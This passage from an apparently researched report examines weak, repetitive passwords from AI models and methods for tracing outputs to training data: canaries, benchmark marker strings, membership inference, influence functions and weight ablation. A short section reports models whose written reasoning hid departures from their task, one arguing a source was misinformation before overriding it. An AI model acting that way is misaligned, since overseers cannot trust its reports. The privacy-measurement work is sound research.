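The same weakness appears in newer models. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked each of six models for 1,000 random 16-character strings, drawn from a set of 95 characters. None of the six used the characters evenly. Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of the 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 94, but some far more often than others.

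Some evidence points the other way. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models it tested chose four-digit PINs almost evenly, although many of the same models were badly biased when choosing a number between −10 and 10. Even a perfectly random PIN has only 13.3 bits, so this result gives little reason to trust passwords that models invent.

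Another vendor, GitGuardian, ran the widest password test, collecting 200 passwords from each of 40 models. Only 35 per cent of the passwords from Claude Opus 4.6 were distinct. This is compatible with Irregular's figure of 60 per cent, because repeats accumulate as the sample grows. The GPT-5 models never repeated a password, but their passwords still followed recognisable patterns.

GitGuardian then looked for model-made passwords in real use. It built a simple statistical profile of which characters each model tends to put after others, and compared these profiles with 34 million passwords that appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. About 28,000 passwords, or one in 1,200, fitted a profile. GitGuardian concluded that the problem was not widespread, even though the company sells a tool to combat it.

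Even the 28,000 figure is uncertain, because the profiles would produce that many matches if they wrongly matched just one ordinary password in 1,200. GitGuardian set strict thresholds to avoid false matches, but these also miss genuine cases. The better evidence is 41 code changes that contained a password matching Anthropic's models and named Claude as a co-author.

### Memory or habit?

Invicti thinks the models reuse example secrets, which are common in the public code they were trained on. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies which found, more generally, that models may base their code suggestions on insecure code in their training data.

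Models may well have recalled the most common value in Invicti's study from their training data. It is a placeholder made of ordinary English words, of the kind that programming tutorials use, and models from different companies wrote it. However, a model that had never seen this exact placeholder might still guess it by putting the same few words together as filler.

The password Claude gave most often is harder to classify, since nobody has identified a source for it. Most of the other passwords Claude gave rearranged the same fragments, which looks more like a habit than the recitation of a memorized string. On GitHub, Irregular found fragments typical of passwords from other Claude and Gemini models, but it thinks these came from passwords that models had already written for people. GitGuardian found one four-character fragment in passwords from four companies' models. Those companies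 may have trained their models on overlapping text, or on text that other companies' models had written.

The distinction between invented and memorized passwords may also fade with time. Once people publish code containing a password that a model invented, a later model can memorize it from that code.

When people use passwords that a model invented, it is harder to tell whether a model that outputs a working password copied it or generated it. A working random token is strong evidence of recall or copying, but a random-looking password is not if its owner got it from a model. A model may give the same password to another user even if it never appeared in the training data, in which case scrubbing the data would not prevent it.

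### Leaving the choice to a generator

An agent can avoid this problem by calling a secure random generator, which every major operating system provides, instead of writing the characters itself. This usually takes one line of code. People who need a password for themselves can use a password manager.

The kind of random number generator matters. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code to pick random numbers, and the models called a general-purpose generator without giving it a fresh starting value. The environment apparently started the generator from the same state every time, so the numbers repeated. Telling the models to start it from the clock largely solved this for statistical purposes, but it would be a poor way to make a password. A clock that counts whole seconds gives only 86,400 possible starting values a day, or about 16 bits, and such a starting time can be recoverable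 decades later, as the seeds of the standard elliptic curves show.

Guo and colleagues would rather have models produce randomness without outside help. In their method, the model writes two strings and compares them character by character, which cancels much of the bias. But they designed it for sampling from statistical distributions, and with 16-character strings it yields at most 16 bits of randomness.

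Models use randomness well when they are given it. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave four recent models random numbers for a yes-or-no choice, and the models followed them in 383 of 384 answers. For a password, the code can write the output of a random number generator straight to the settings file, so the model never has to handle it.

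That also keeps the password out of the conversation. Gemini 3 Pro warned Irregular's researchers not to use a password it had generated because it had passed through servers. Irregular says this misrepresents the risk, because the real problem is that the password is weak. GitGuardian also counts the exposure as a problem, because the model's provider receives the password and the agent may save it in a log.

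Security instructions to coding agents help to some extent. For *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code and Codex build 400 applications. Half of the applications were built with an extra paragraph of security requirements, which included keeping secrets out of the code. The paragraph reduced reported weaknesses per application by about a third. That figure covers every kind of weakness, from missing browser protections to outdated packages, so the effect on secrets alone could be larger or smaller. Irregular recommends such instructions only as a supplement to technical controls that stop an agent from using a password it made up.

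Model-generated passwords already in use will stay weak even if future models generate stronger ones. The OECD's *AI-Generated Passwords Found Predictable and Insecure, Experts Warn* (2026) relays the experts' advice to replace them. A person can change an email password in a minute, but a company first has to find out which of its passwords an agent wrote.

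## Tracing an output back to the training data

The most direct way to find out whether a model memorized a working password it wrote is to search its training data. Usually only the developer can do this, because most companies keep the data private. A developer can also plant test strings in the data before training, or train the model again without certain documents. These experiments give stronger evidence than a search, but they cost much more.

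### Searching for a match

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes all of OLMo's training data, which for the 32-billion-parameter version is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace can highlight passages in OLMo's answers that occur word for word in that data and show the documents that contain them.

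Reading trillions of tokens for every answer would take far too long, so the developers built an index in advance. The index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. To find the longest match for some part of an answer, the program finds where that part would fall in the list. The entries on either side point to the training passages with the longest matches. Each step of the search halves the range, so about 40 steps are enough for a trillion tokens.

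The program keeps only the most distinctive matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It measures distinctiveness by how common each token is in the training data, so it would normally keep a match on a long random key. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match, merges the matches that overlap and ranks the documents by relevance. Tracing an answer of average length takes about 4.5 seconds.

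A match with the training data does not prove that the model recalled the text. In one example from OLMoTrace's developers, OLMo solves a competition problem and writes out the calculation showing that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The same line appears in its training data but, as with counting to 1000, a capable model would probably have written it anyway. The developers warn users not to treat the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the answer.

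A match with the training data is stronger evidence of recall when matches are less likely to occur by chance. Suppose the training data contains 2 million of the club's membership numbers. A model that follows the check-digit formula and picks the other digits at random chooses from 100 million well-formed numbers, so it will match one in the training data 2 per cent of the time. A match is therefore up to 50 times more likely if the model recalled the number. Learning only that the number belongs to a member is weaker evidence, since recall makes that at most five times more likely.

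Finding a random 128-bit token in the training data is practically proof that the model recalled it, unless the model could have copied it. A match is much weaker evidence of recall when the output is the kind of password that models invent.

Finding no match does not prove that the model derived the key from rules, either. OLMoTrace looks for exact matches, so it would miss a product key that a web page prints in encoded form or with spaces instead of hyphens. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables, each of which interrupts the match. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first, though it did well on passages of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable.

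The search must also cover every stage of training. After the main stage, OLMo was trained on another 34 billion tokens of selected text, and on 1.6 billion tokens to make it behave as an assistant. OLMoTrace searches both sets, and it found the line about 210 combinations in the assistant training data, so a search of only the web text might have missed it.

### Deleting text and training again

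Researchers can delete a passage from the training data and train a new model to see whether it still produces the passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this for tens of thousands of passages at once in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*.

Researchers trained models with between 350 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether it wrote the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 passages. The researchers deleted these 50-token passages from the data and trained a new model of the same kind from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40 per cent of them.

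Most of this text was still in the training data in slightly different form. Liu and colleagues looked up a random sample of the surviving passages and for each one found near-copies that the deletion had missed. Many of the passages were standard web text, such as pages from a genealogy site that differ mainly in the surname. A search for exact copies would have found none, which could have led someone to conclude that the model had derived the passages.

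The researchers then deleted any training text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the passages. This removed about 31 per cent of the training data, and the new model could complete only about 1 per cent of the passages. The passages it could still complete were mostly patterns that a model can continue by rule, such as counting in Roman numerals.

The 40 per cent figure does not apply to random keys. Web pages often share a template, but independently generated keys have little in common beyond a standard prefix. A model could complete a deleted key only if the data still contained that key in some other form.

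But that other form can be badly damaged. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took short texts too recent for existing models to have seen. They trained the models further on up to 2,000 versions of a text, each with about half its tokens replaced by random ones. Even a model with 500 million parameters could then complete the original word for word. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) confirmed the general finding with an OLMo model of 1.5 billion parameters, which completed 74.4 per cent of the test sequences without having seen them in that exact form.

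### Planted strings and exposure

Researchers rarely know how many copies of a real secret the training data contains, or in what form. They can avoid this problem by planting a random string, called a canary, in the training data before training.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure called *exposure* for these tests. After training, the researchers list every string they could have planted, in order of the probability the model gives it, and find the rank of the one they did plant. With N candidates:

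exposure = log₂ N − log₂ rank

Nine random digits allow a billion candidates. If the model ranks the planted number first, the result is:

exposure = log₂ 1,000,000,000 − log₂ 1 = 29.9 − 0 = 29.9 bits

This is the number's entire entropy, so someone who tried the candidates in the model's order would guess it on the first attempt. If the number ranked 1,000th, its exposure would be about 19.9 bits, and guessing it would take 1,000 attempts.

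Carlini and colleagues trained a tiny model, with about 600,000 parameters, on five megabytes of financial news to which they had added one sentence containing a random nine-digit number. The model ranked that number first, the highest possible result, and gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by a single digit.

Luck is easy to rule out. A model that had learned nothing about the planted number would give it a random rank, with a one-in-a-billion chance of ranking it first and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching an exposure of 10 bits. The model also couldn't have derived the number from a rule, because the researchers chose the digits at random.

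But a model may never write a number even if it ranks that number first. In this experiment, the most likely digit after the opening words was not the first digit of the planted number, so greedy decoding from those words would have gotten the first digit wrong.

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which uses exposure to study codes planted during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), notes that exposure values depend on the set of candidates. This matters for numbers with a check digit. Suppose a tester ranks a membership number against all one billion nine-digit strings. A model that had learned the check-digit formula but memorized none of the numbers could rank the 100 million well-formed strings above the rest. A typical well-formed number would then rank about 50 millionth and have an exposure of 4.3 bits without any recall. Comparing the number only with other well-formed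 ones removes this effect and lowers the maximum exposure to 26.6 bits.

Google applied the method to Smart Compose, a feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Its model was trained on the emails of millions of users, so it could have shown strangers a secret it had memorized. The researchers planted short sequences of random words between 1 and 10,000 times among about a billion training sequences. Sequences planted only a few times had negligible exposure, and even with 10,000 copies, exposure reached only about 10 bits, too low for the researchers to extract the words.

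Memorization depends on the type of string as well as the number of copies. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that canaries made of rare tokens were easier to memorize than ones made of random tokens. Planting a rare-token canary 16 times instead of once doubled the measured risk.

A string planted in the training data shows how readily a model memorizes strings of that kind, but not whether it memorized a particular key that somebody else leaked.

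### Marker strings in benchmarks

Some commercial models have already been trained on a planted string. In 2022 the makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, put a random hexadecimal string in its files. They wanted developers to leave every document containing the string out of their training data, so that models could not learn the answers in advance. *reasons to care about canary strings* lists five models that have reproduced the string anyway: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

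If a model writes the marker without help, the marker must have been in its training data, because the 32 hexadecimal digits can hold up to 128 bits and no public rule generates them. The tester only has to check that the marker was not in the prompt and that the chatbot did not look it up on the web.

The source of the marker in the training data is less certain. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* concludes from Gemini's success that Google probably trained it on a broad set of benchmark data. But *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* points out that the marker can appear in other posts. Some blog posts about AI testing contain it, and several later benchmarks include it in their own markers.

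Dave Orr of Google has confirmed that the company does not filter by the marker. Google instead tries to remove text that contains the benchmark questions. Gemini could therefore have learned the marker from a blog post without seeing the tests. Similarly, a model that reproduces a leaked key has certainly seen it somewhere, but the output doesn't identify the page where it leaked.

### Comparing models trained with and without a document

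Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured how much difference a particular document makes. This is the test of what a model would have done without the copies, turned into an experiment. They defined the counterfactual memorization of a document x as:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x), with x in S] − E[M(A(S′), x), with x not in S′]

S and S′ are random samples of the training data, and A(S) is a model trained on S. M is the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly, given the tokens before them. E is the average over many samples and training runs. The score is therefore the average accuracy of models trained on x minus the average accuracy of models not trained on it.

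Researchers trained 400 models on each of three text collections, which they had cut to about 2.1 million documents each. Each model trained on a random quarter of its collection, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and about 300 had not. The researchers could therefore use the same 400 models to score every document in the collection.

Two models would have taken less compute, but training involves chance, and the resulting noise can hide the effect of a single document. The scores became fairly stable with about 100 models. All the models were small, with 112 million parameters.

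Training on a text improved models' predictions of it most when the text was unusual. For one notice written entirely in capitals, models that had trained on it were 65 percentage points more accurate at predicting its tokens than models that had not. The difference was less than 4 points for each of two almost identical investment notices, because models that had not seen one of them had often seen something very similar.

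For the same reason, a researcher who wants to test whether models memorized a secret must leave every copy of it out of the training data. The Walk Score key that appeared 57,029 times in one web crawl would score near zero if the researcher left out only one page containing it, even if every model had memorized it.

Random keys have an advantage in such a test. Chance differences between two training runs may change how well a model predicts a news story, but they won't cause it to write a 128-bit key it has never seen. If a model trained with the key can write it and an otherwise similar model trained without it cannot, those two models are enough to trace the key to the training data. *TRAP* (2026) estimates counterfactual memorization from a single pair of such models. The estimate is right on average, but for a partly predictable string, such as an email address, a single pair could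 still give a misleading result.

Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced the cost by running ten experiments during a single training run on 210 billion tokens. Together the experiments changed only 1.8 per cent of the training data, and in a separate test, any interference between them was negligible. A developer could likewise plant strings during a training run it already planned to do.

### Influence functions

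Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a document without training another model. For a training document z and an answer q, the usual formula is:

influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient, ∇L, describes how L changes when each weight changes slightly. The Hessian, H, describes how the gradient of the average error over the training data changes as the weights change. The influence is large and positive if adjusting the weights to fit z also makes the model more likely to write q.

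For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used an approximation to study two Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, such as the slope of a line through two points. They ranked 5 million training documents, containing 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each answer.

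| What the most influential documents contained | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to a factual question (top 500) | 55% of questions | 30% of questions |
| The answer to a mathematical question (top 500) | 7.4% of questions | None |
| A method for calculating slopes (top 100) | 16 of 20 slope questions | All 20 slope questions |

For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the 5 million documents contained answers to individual steps, but none of these answers were in the 500 most influential documents. A text search would have found them, but judging by the influence scores, the model hardly used them. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to others with different numbers, as one would expect if the models had learned a method.

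A model that computes a check digit may likewise draw on explanations of the formula and on programs that apply it, though Ruis and colleagues did not test this. They describe their results as evidence rather than proof. They ranked only a small sample of the training data, so documents outside it might have contained the answers and had more influence. They think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. Their analysis also left out the later training that turned the models into assistants.

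*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, November 2026) was the first controlled test of influence functions on pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from general text. The researchers trained small models with and without the sentences that supported a fact or a grammatical pattern. They selected cases that only the model with those sentences had learned, then checked whether influence functions ranked the sentences highly.

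Influence functions worked on average, but their results for individual facts were weak. At most 35 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For a model trained on Wikipedia, the best figure was 26 per cent, and many of the other sentences mentioned only one part. A keyword search did worse on facts in the main comparison, but for one grammatical pattern all of its top results were relevant, compared with at most 30 per cent for influence functions.

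In theory, the estimates should contain errors, because the formula assumes that training has minimized the model's average error, and developers usually stop before that point. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the results of actually changing the data. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), redundant and distracting text makes such methods less accurate, so a key with thousands of copies would be hard to trace.

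Different methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. In a dispute over a leaked random key, a text search would be more convincing, because only a document that contains the key in some form can be its source. Influence functions are more useful for strings such as membership numbers, which the model could have recalled or computed.

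### Testing closed models from outside

Outsiders can use few of these methods on a commercial model whose weights and training data are private.

| Method | What it requires | What an outsider can do with a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | The full training data | Search the public web instead |
| Planted strings | Control over part of the training data | Publish a string and hope that a developer collects it |
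| Benchmark markers | A way to question the model | Run the full test |
| Retraining | The data and a great deal of computing | Nothing |
| Influence functions | The data and the weights | Nothing |

As with the keys that coding assistants suggested, finding a random key on the public web is good evidence that the model recalled it, but a failed search is only weak evidence that it didn't.

Publishing a string also gives one-sided evidence. If a later model writes it unaided, a copy must have reached the training data. If none ever does, the developer may not have collected the page, or the model may have trained on the string without memorizing it, as Smart Compose did with rare strings.

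*dattri-LLM* (2026) offers an open software library for tracing outputs to training data in large models. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adjusts a model slightly towards an output and slightly away from it, then looks for the training documents on which the two versions differ most. Both approaches need the model's weights and training documents, so they mostly help people who already have access to them.

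A company that has its own training data can use much simpler tools. The core of OLMoTrace is free software and works for any model whose provider has the full training data. If Meta indexed its assistant's training text, it could check within seconds whether the British man's phone number was in it.

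## Signs of recall in a model's probabilities, behaviour and weights

People without access to the training data can still test a model for recall. They can look at the probability it gives each token, change the rule it has to follow, or read the working it writes out. If the developer has published the weights, they can also remove some of them and see what the model can no longer do.

### Confidence in each token

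A model that has memorized a random key can predict each token from the ones before it, while a model inventing a key only needs tokens that fit the format. Yuqing Nie and five colleagues compared the two cases in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, using 622 secrets that StarCoder2-15B, an open coding model, wrote to fill gaps in public code.

Half of the secrets were real and half were invented. There were 100 of each for Google's programming services, Stripe's test environment and Tencent's cloud, and 11 of each for a type of Google login identifier. The researchers counted a secret as real if the service accepted it, or they found it on GitHub and it wasn't an example from documentation.

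The first few tokens of a real Google key usually had low probabilities, but the probabilities rose quickly and were above 0.9 by the tenth token. Ten tokens in a row at 0.9 have a combined probability of about 35 per cent, whereas the chance of guessing ten random digits is one in 10 billion. In the invented keys, the probabilities at the tenth token were scattered between 0 and 0.9. The real keys also had a larger gap in probability between each token and the next most likely one. Their tokens more often contained several characters, perhaps because the model was repeating the chunks into which the key was split during training.

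The differences in probability were statistically significant for every type of secret, but they were differences between averages. Some tokens in invented keys had high probabilities, so a tester could misjudge an individual key. Some of the "invented" keys may also have been real ones that their owners had revoked and deleted from public code.

Nie's team did not test whether a correctly derived string would look just as confident, because no public rule produces these keys. Whether it would depends on how much of the string the rule determines. For the club's nine-digit membership numbers, the probabilities should look roughly like this:

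| How the model produces the number | First eight digits | Check digit |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Close to 100% after the first few | Close to 100% |
| Derivation | About 10% each | Close to 100% |
| Guess | About 10% each, or uneven out of habit | About 10% |

Therefore, only confidence in the eight free digits, not the check digit, is evidence of recall. If a rule determines the whole string, as in counting from 1 to 1000, a model that can apply the rule will be confident throughout, so its probabilities cannot distinguish recall from derivation. A model copying from the prompt will also look confident.

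Habit can also produce high probabilities, as in the passwords that GPT-5.2 invented. High probabilities show that a model is not choosing at random, but they may not distinguish memory from habit.

Probabilities are also harder to interpret when a model reasons before it answers. The model may choose a number in its reasoning and then copy it into the answer, where every digit will look certain. The informative probabilities are those from where the number first appeared, but users of commercial models often can't see that text.

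### Membership inference

*Membership inference* relies on models predicting text from their training data slightly better than new text. Most methods score each text by how well the model predicts it, and a high score suggests that the model trained on that text. Researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

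A simple score confuses familiar text with text that is easy to predict anyway. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a stronger method that corrects for this. It trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and measures how badly each predicts it. It then checks which group the target model's error, ℓ, fits better:

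score = p(ℓ | text in the training data) ÷ p(ℓ | text not in the training data)

A score of 1 gives no information either way.

The researchers trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. When the models saw each text once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. It rose when models saw the same texts repeatedly, reaching 0.797 for one model after ten passes through its data. This suggests that the method does poorly on large models because training once on one web page among millions has only a small effect on the model, which later training can weaken further.

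For many individual texts, the method was right only about half the time, and its answer could change if the researchers shuffled the training data.

Even the highest scores were weak evidence that a text was in the training data. Half of all the texts were in it, compared with 713 of the 1,000 with the highest scores. A top score therefore raised the odds from even to about 2.5 to 1. If there were good reason to start at 1 to 20, as with a membership list that a club never published, the same evidence would raise the odds only to about 1 to 8.

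Some earlier studies reported an AUC of around 0.8, but they compared training texts with texts written after the model's training ended, so a method could do well by recognizing newer topics. Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, compare four recent studies and report AUCs for three of them, ranging from about 0.5 to 0.7. They also object that averages can hide a small number of strongly memorized texts. This matters for secrets, since a random key has no near-copies that would help a model predict it without having seen it. The exposure tests with planted numbers are better suited to such strings.

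A model also can't necessarily write a text that was in its training data. Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of the 713 texts with a meaningful probability. They would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of extracting the easiest one. When a model has already written a working key, the key is usually better evidence than a membership score.

### Changing the rule

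If a model gives the correct check digit for a book number, it may have calculated the digit or remembered the whole number. A tester can try to find out by changing the formula. In the number 978-0-306-40615-7, suppose every second digit now counts seven times instead of three:

1 × 27 + 7 × 22 = 181

The check digit becomes 9, because 190 is the next multiple of ten. A model that follows the new rule will write 9, while one that repeats the printed number will write 7.

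Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied this idea to 11 kinds of task. In one, models had to add two-digit numbers in unfamiliar number bases. Base 9, for example, has no digit 9 and carries at nine, so 15 + 26 is 42 instead of 41. To check that a model understood the base, the researchers also asked it which number comes after a given one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

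| Base | Next number | Addition, answer only | Addition, step by step | Step by step, after 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98 | 82 | 60 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 90 | 23 | 39 | 88 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 91 | 38 | 57 | 87 |
| 16 | 100 | 63 | 74 | 89 |

GPT-4 usually understood base 9 but often failed to add in it. It did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to base 10. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so familiarity evidently mattered. There are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, so GPT-4 could have memorized many of the base-10 sums.

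GPT-4 was far better than chance at addition in every base, and 16 worked examples raised its score in base 9 from 39 to 88 per cent. It could not have memorised thousands of other sums from 16 examples, so it must have had some general ability to add. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum.

Shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, separate difficulty from familiarity more clearly. A shift of 13 takes the most steps to decode, because larger shifts are shorter in the other direction (a shift of 25 is the same as one step the other way). But 13 is also by far the most common shift online, where people use it to hide puzzle answers and plot spoilers. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT models on these ciphers in 2023. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths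 and McCoy, 2024) extended the work to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1, using seven-letter words and all 25 shifts.

When the models wrote out their steps, their accuracy generally fell as the number of steps grew, as one would expect from an error-prone calculation, but it jumped at 13 steps, which suggests memory. GPT-4's accuracy also ranged from 26 to 70 per cent depending on how probable the correct answer was as a piece of text, and it did much better on common words than on nonsense. This would make it harder for the model to compute a product key, which looks like nonsense.

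OpenAI's o1, an early model trained specifically to reason, did much better than its predecessors on many tests of this kind, but it still showed the same general patterns, according to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024).

More recent models also have trouble with unfamiliar rules. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and found that models often gave the answer that was right under the normal rules. The largest model it discusses, with 32 billion parameters, adapted only partly. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the score of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent when the rules contradicted what it had learned. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) reports that open models did especially badly when familiar programming symbols swapped meanings or were replaced by new ones.

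*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) set the same 80 programming problems in mainstream languages and in five very rare ones. The best scores were 100 per cent in the mainstream languages and 11.2 per cent in the rare ones. A model may fail in a rare language because it does not know the grammar, even if it knows how to solve the problem, so this gap is weaker evidence of recitation than a drop in scores when one rule of arithmetic is changed.

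*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains the nearest recent equivalent of the base-9 test. Eight open reasoning models had 32 attempts at each addition or multiplication problem, with numbers of up to ten digits. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once, but an average of 40 per cent of the base-7 multiplication problems remained unsolved. These results differ in operation as well as base, so the unfamiliar base doesn't account for the whole gap.

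One of the smallest models in that study was probably calculating, with frequent slips, when it added three-digit numbers in base 7. It solved 8 per cent of the problems at the first attempt and 98 per cent within 32 attempts. Random guessing cannot explain this, since 32 guesses among roughly 600 possible sums would succeed only about 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't look like recall either, because a model that had memorized the sums should get them right at the first attempt.

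Most of these figures come from open models well behind the leading models of late 2026. The leading models can also write a short program for any number base, so a current agent should have little trouble with an altered check-digit formula. But success would only show that the agent can calculate, and it might still have recalled the particular membership number it wrote last week.

Failure in other bases is also ambiguous evidence of recall. A model may have learned a procedure that works only in base 10 and still use it to add numbers it has never seen together. Its sums would count as derived, because deleting any one of them from the training data would not change the model's answer.

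### Written working

If a model writes out the products, the total and the remainder before giving a check digit, anyone can verify the steps. The steps prove that the digit follows from the rule but not that the model needed them, because it might have recalled the number and then written a calculation that led to it.

Stopping the model from writing out its steps is a better test. GPT-4 scored zero on most shift ciphers when it had to answer directly and averaged 32 per cent when it wrote out its steps, so the steps helped. A tester can also change a number in those steps and let the model continue. If the check digit changes to match, the model was using that number.

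The working a model shows explains only the part of the string that it computes. For example, a model may show how it calculates a check digit for eight digits that it recalled from somebody's membership card, so the tester still has to ask where those eight digits came from.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out what mattered. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines models that had to represent a source faithfully and sometimes did not. When GPT-4o departed from the source, its reasoning most often discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. A Claude Sonnet model usually argued that the source was misinformation before departing from it. Its reasoning looked responsible, and only a reader who knew the original instruction could tell that the model had replaced the task.

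In one test in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), GPT-5 gave the answer but declined to share its reasoning on 99 of 100 items. None of the other models compared did this.

A log of code that the model ran is much stronger evidence of how it produced a string than its written reasoning. The log contains the program, its inputs and its output, so another person can rerun it. If the program applies a public rule and the string appears only in the output, the model derived it. If the string is already in the program or its inputs, the program did not produce it, and the model may have recalled or copied it. The log must also cover web access, because the program could have downloaded the key instead of computing it.

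### Asking the model afterwards

If a user asks where a number came from, the model predicts a plausible reply from the text of the conversation. It has no list of its training documents and no record of the internal computation that produced the number. The software may also have discarded any private reasoning from the earlier answer.

A model's explanation of where a number came from may be correct, but a model that recalled the number and one that invented it can both write that they generated it from a pattern, as Meta's assistant did in the WhatsApp case. The explanation is useful only if it leads to something a person can check independently, such as a web page that contains the number or a formula that reproduces it.

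### Removing the weights that recitation uses

With access to the weights, researchers can disable part of a model and see which abilities suffer. Merullo and colleagues chose the parts to remove by measuring *curvature*, or how sharply a model's errors increase as its weights change. A small weight change in a particular direction can ruin the recall of a memorized passage. But that direction differs from passage to passage, so these effects mostly disappear in an average over many texts, while directions that many texts share still show high curvature.

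The researchers therefore kept the directions with high average curvature and removed the flatter ones from three layers of OLMo-2 7B. They didn't need a list of passages for the model to forget. On a set of historical quotations that the original model could recite almost perfectly, the edited model succeeded 16.1 per cent of the time. With an earlier method that trains on examples of memorized text, the figure was 60 per cent.

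The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its score on a set of hard mathematics questions fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its score on computer science questions from the same collection barely changed. Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It dropped by 78 per cent on who runs which company but hardly changed on the largest cities of countries.

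Merullo and colleagues left open whether the model had lost memorized sums or specialized machinery for calculating them. Earlier research on how models add numbers makes the second explanation plausible. Nikankin and colleagues found that models combine many narrow rules of thumb. One rule might favour answers in a certain range, while another favours answers with a certain last digit. Together the rules can pick out the right sum, though none of them stores it. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a more unified method, in which models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them much like turning the hands of a clock. The two accounts differ on how orderly the procedure is, but neither describes a simple table of memorized sums.

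An edit like this could serve as a rough test of whether a model recalled a string or calculated it. After the edit, memorized passages kept 3 to 16 per cent of their original success rate and arithmetic kept 66 to 74 per cent. Suppose a string behaved like one or the other. If the model still produced it after the edit, that would favour calculation by a factor of at least 4. If it didn't, that would favour recall by a factor of only about 2.5 to 4, because the edit also destroys many correct calculations. The passages were dozens of tokens long, and a short key might behave differently.

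A model's weights don't divide cleanly between recall and rules. Computing a check digit probably uses some of the same fragile weights as reciting a memorized string, so finding that a string depends on those weights would not prove that the model had memorized it.

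## What removing data can and cannot prevent

Merullo and colleagues tried to suppress recall by editing a trained model. A developer can also act earlier by changing the training text or limiting what the model learns from each document. The main methods affect recall and derivation very differently.

| Method | What the developer does | Effect on recall | Effect on derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
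| Scrubbing | Finds and masks sensitive strings before training | Prevents it if the program finds every copy | Almost none |
| Deduplication | Deletes repeated text, leaving one copy | Makes it rarer | Almost none |
| Differential privacy | Limits the influence of each record during training | Makes it rare, unless many records contain the string | None |
| Subject filtering | Deletes every document on a subject | Prevents it for strings found only there | Can prevent it if the rule is also found only there |
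| Unlearning | Changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had been missing | Varies with the method | None, if the developer targets only strings |

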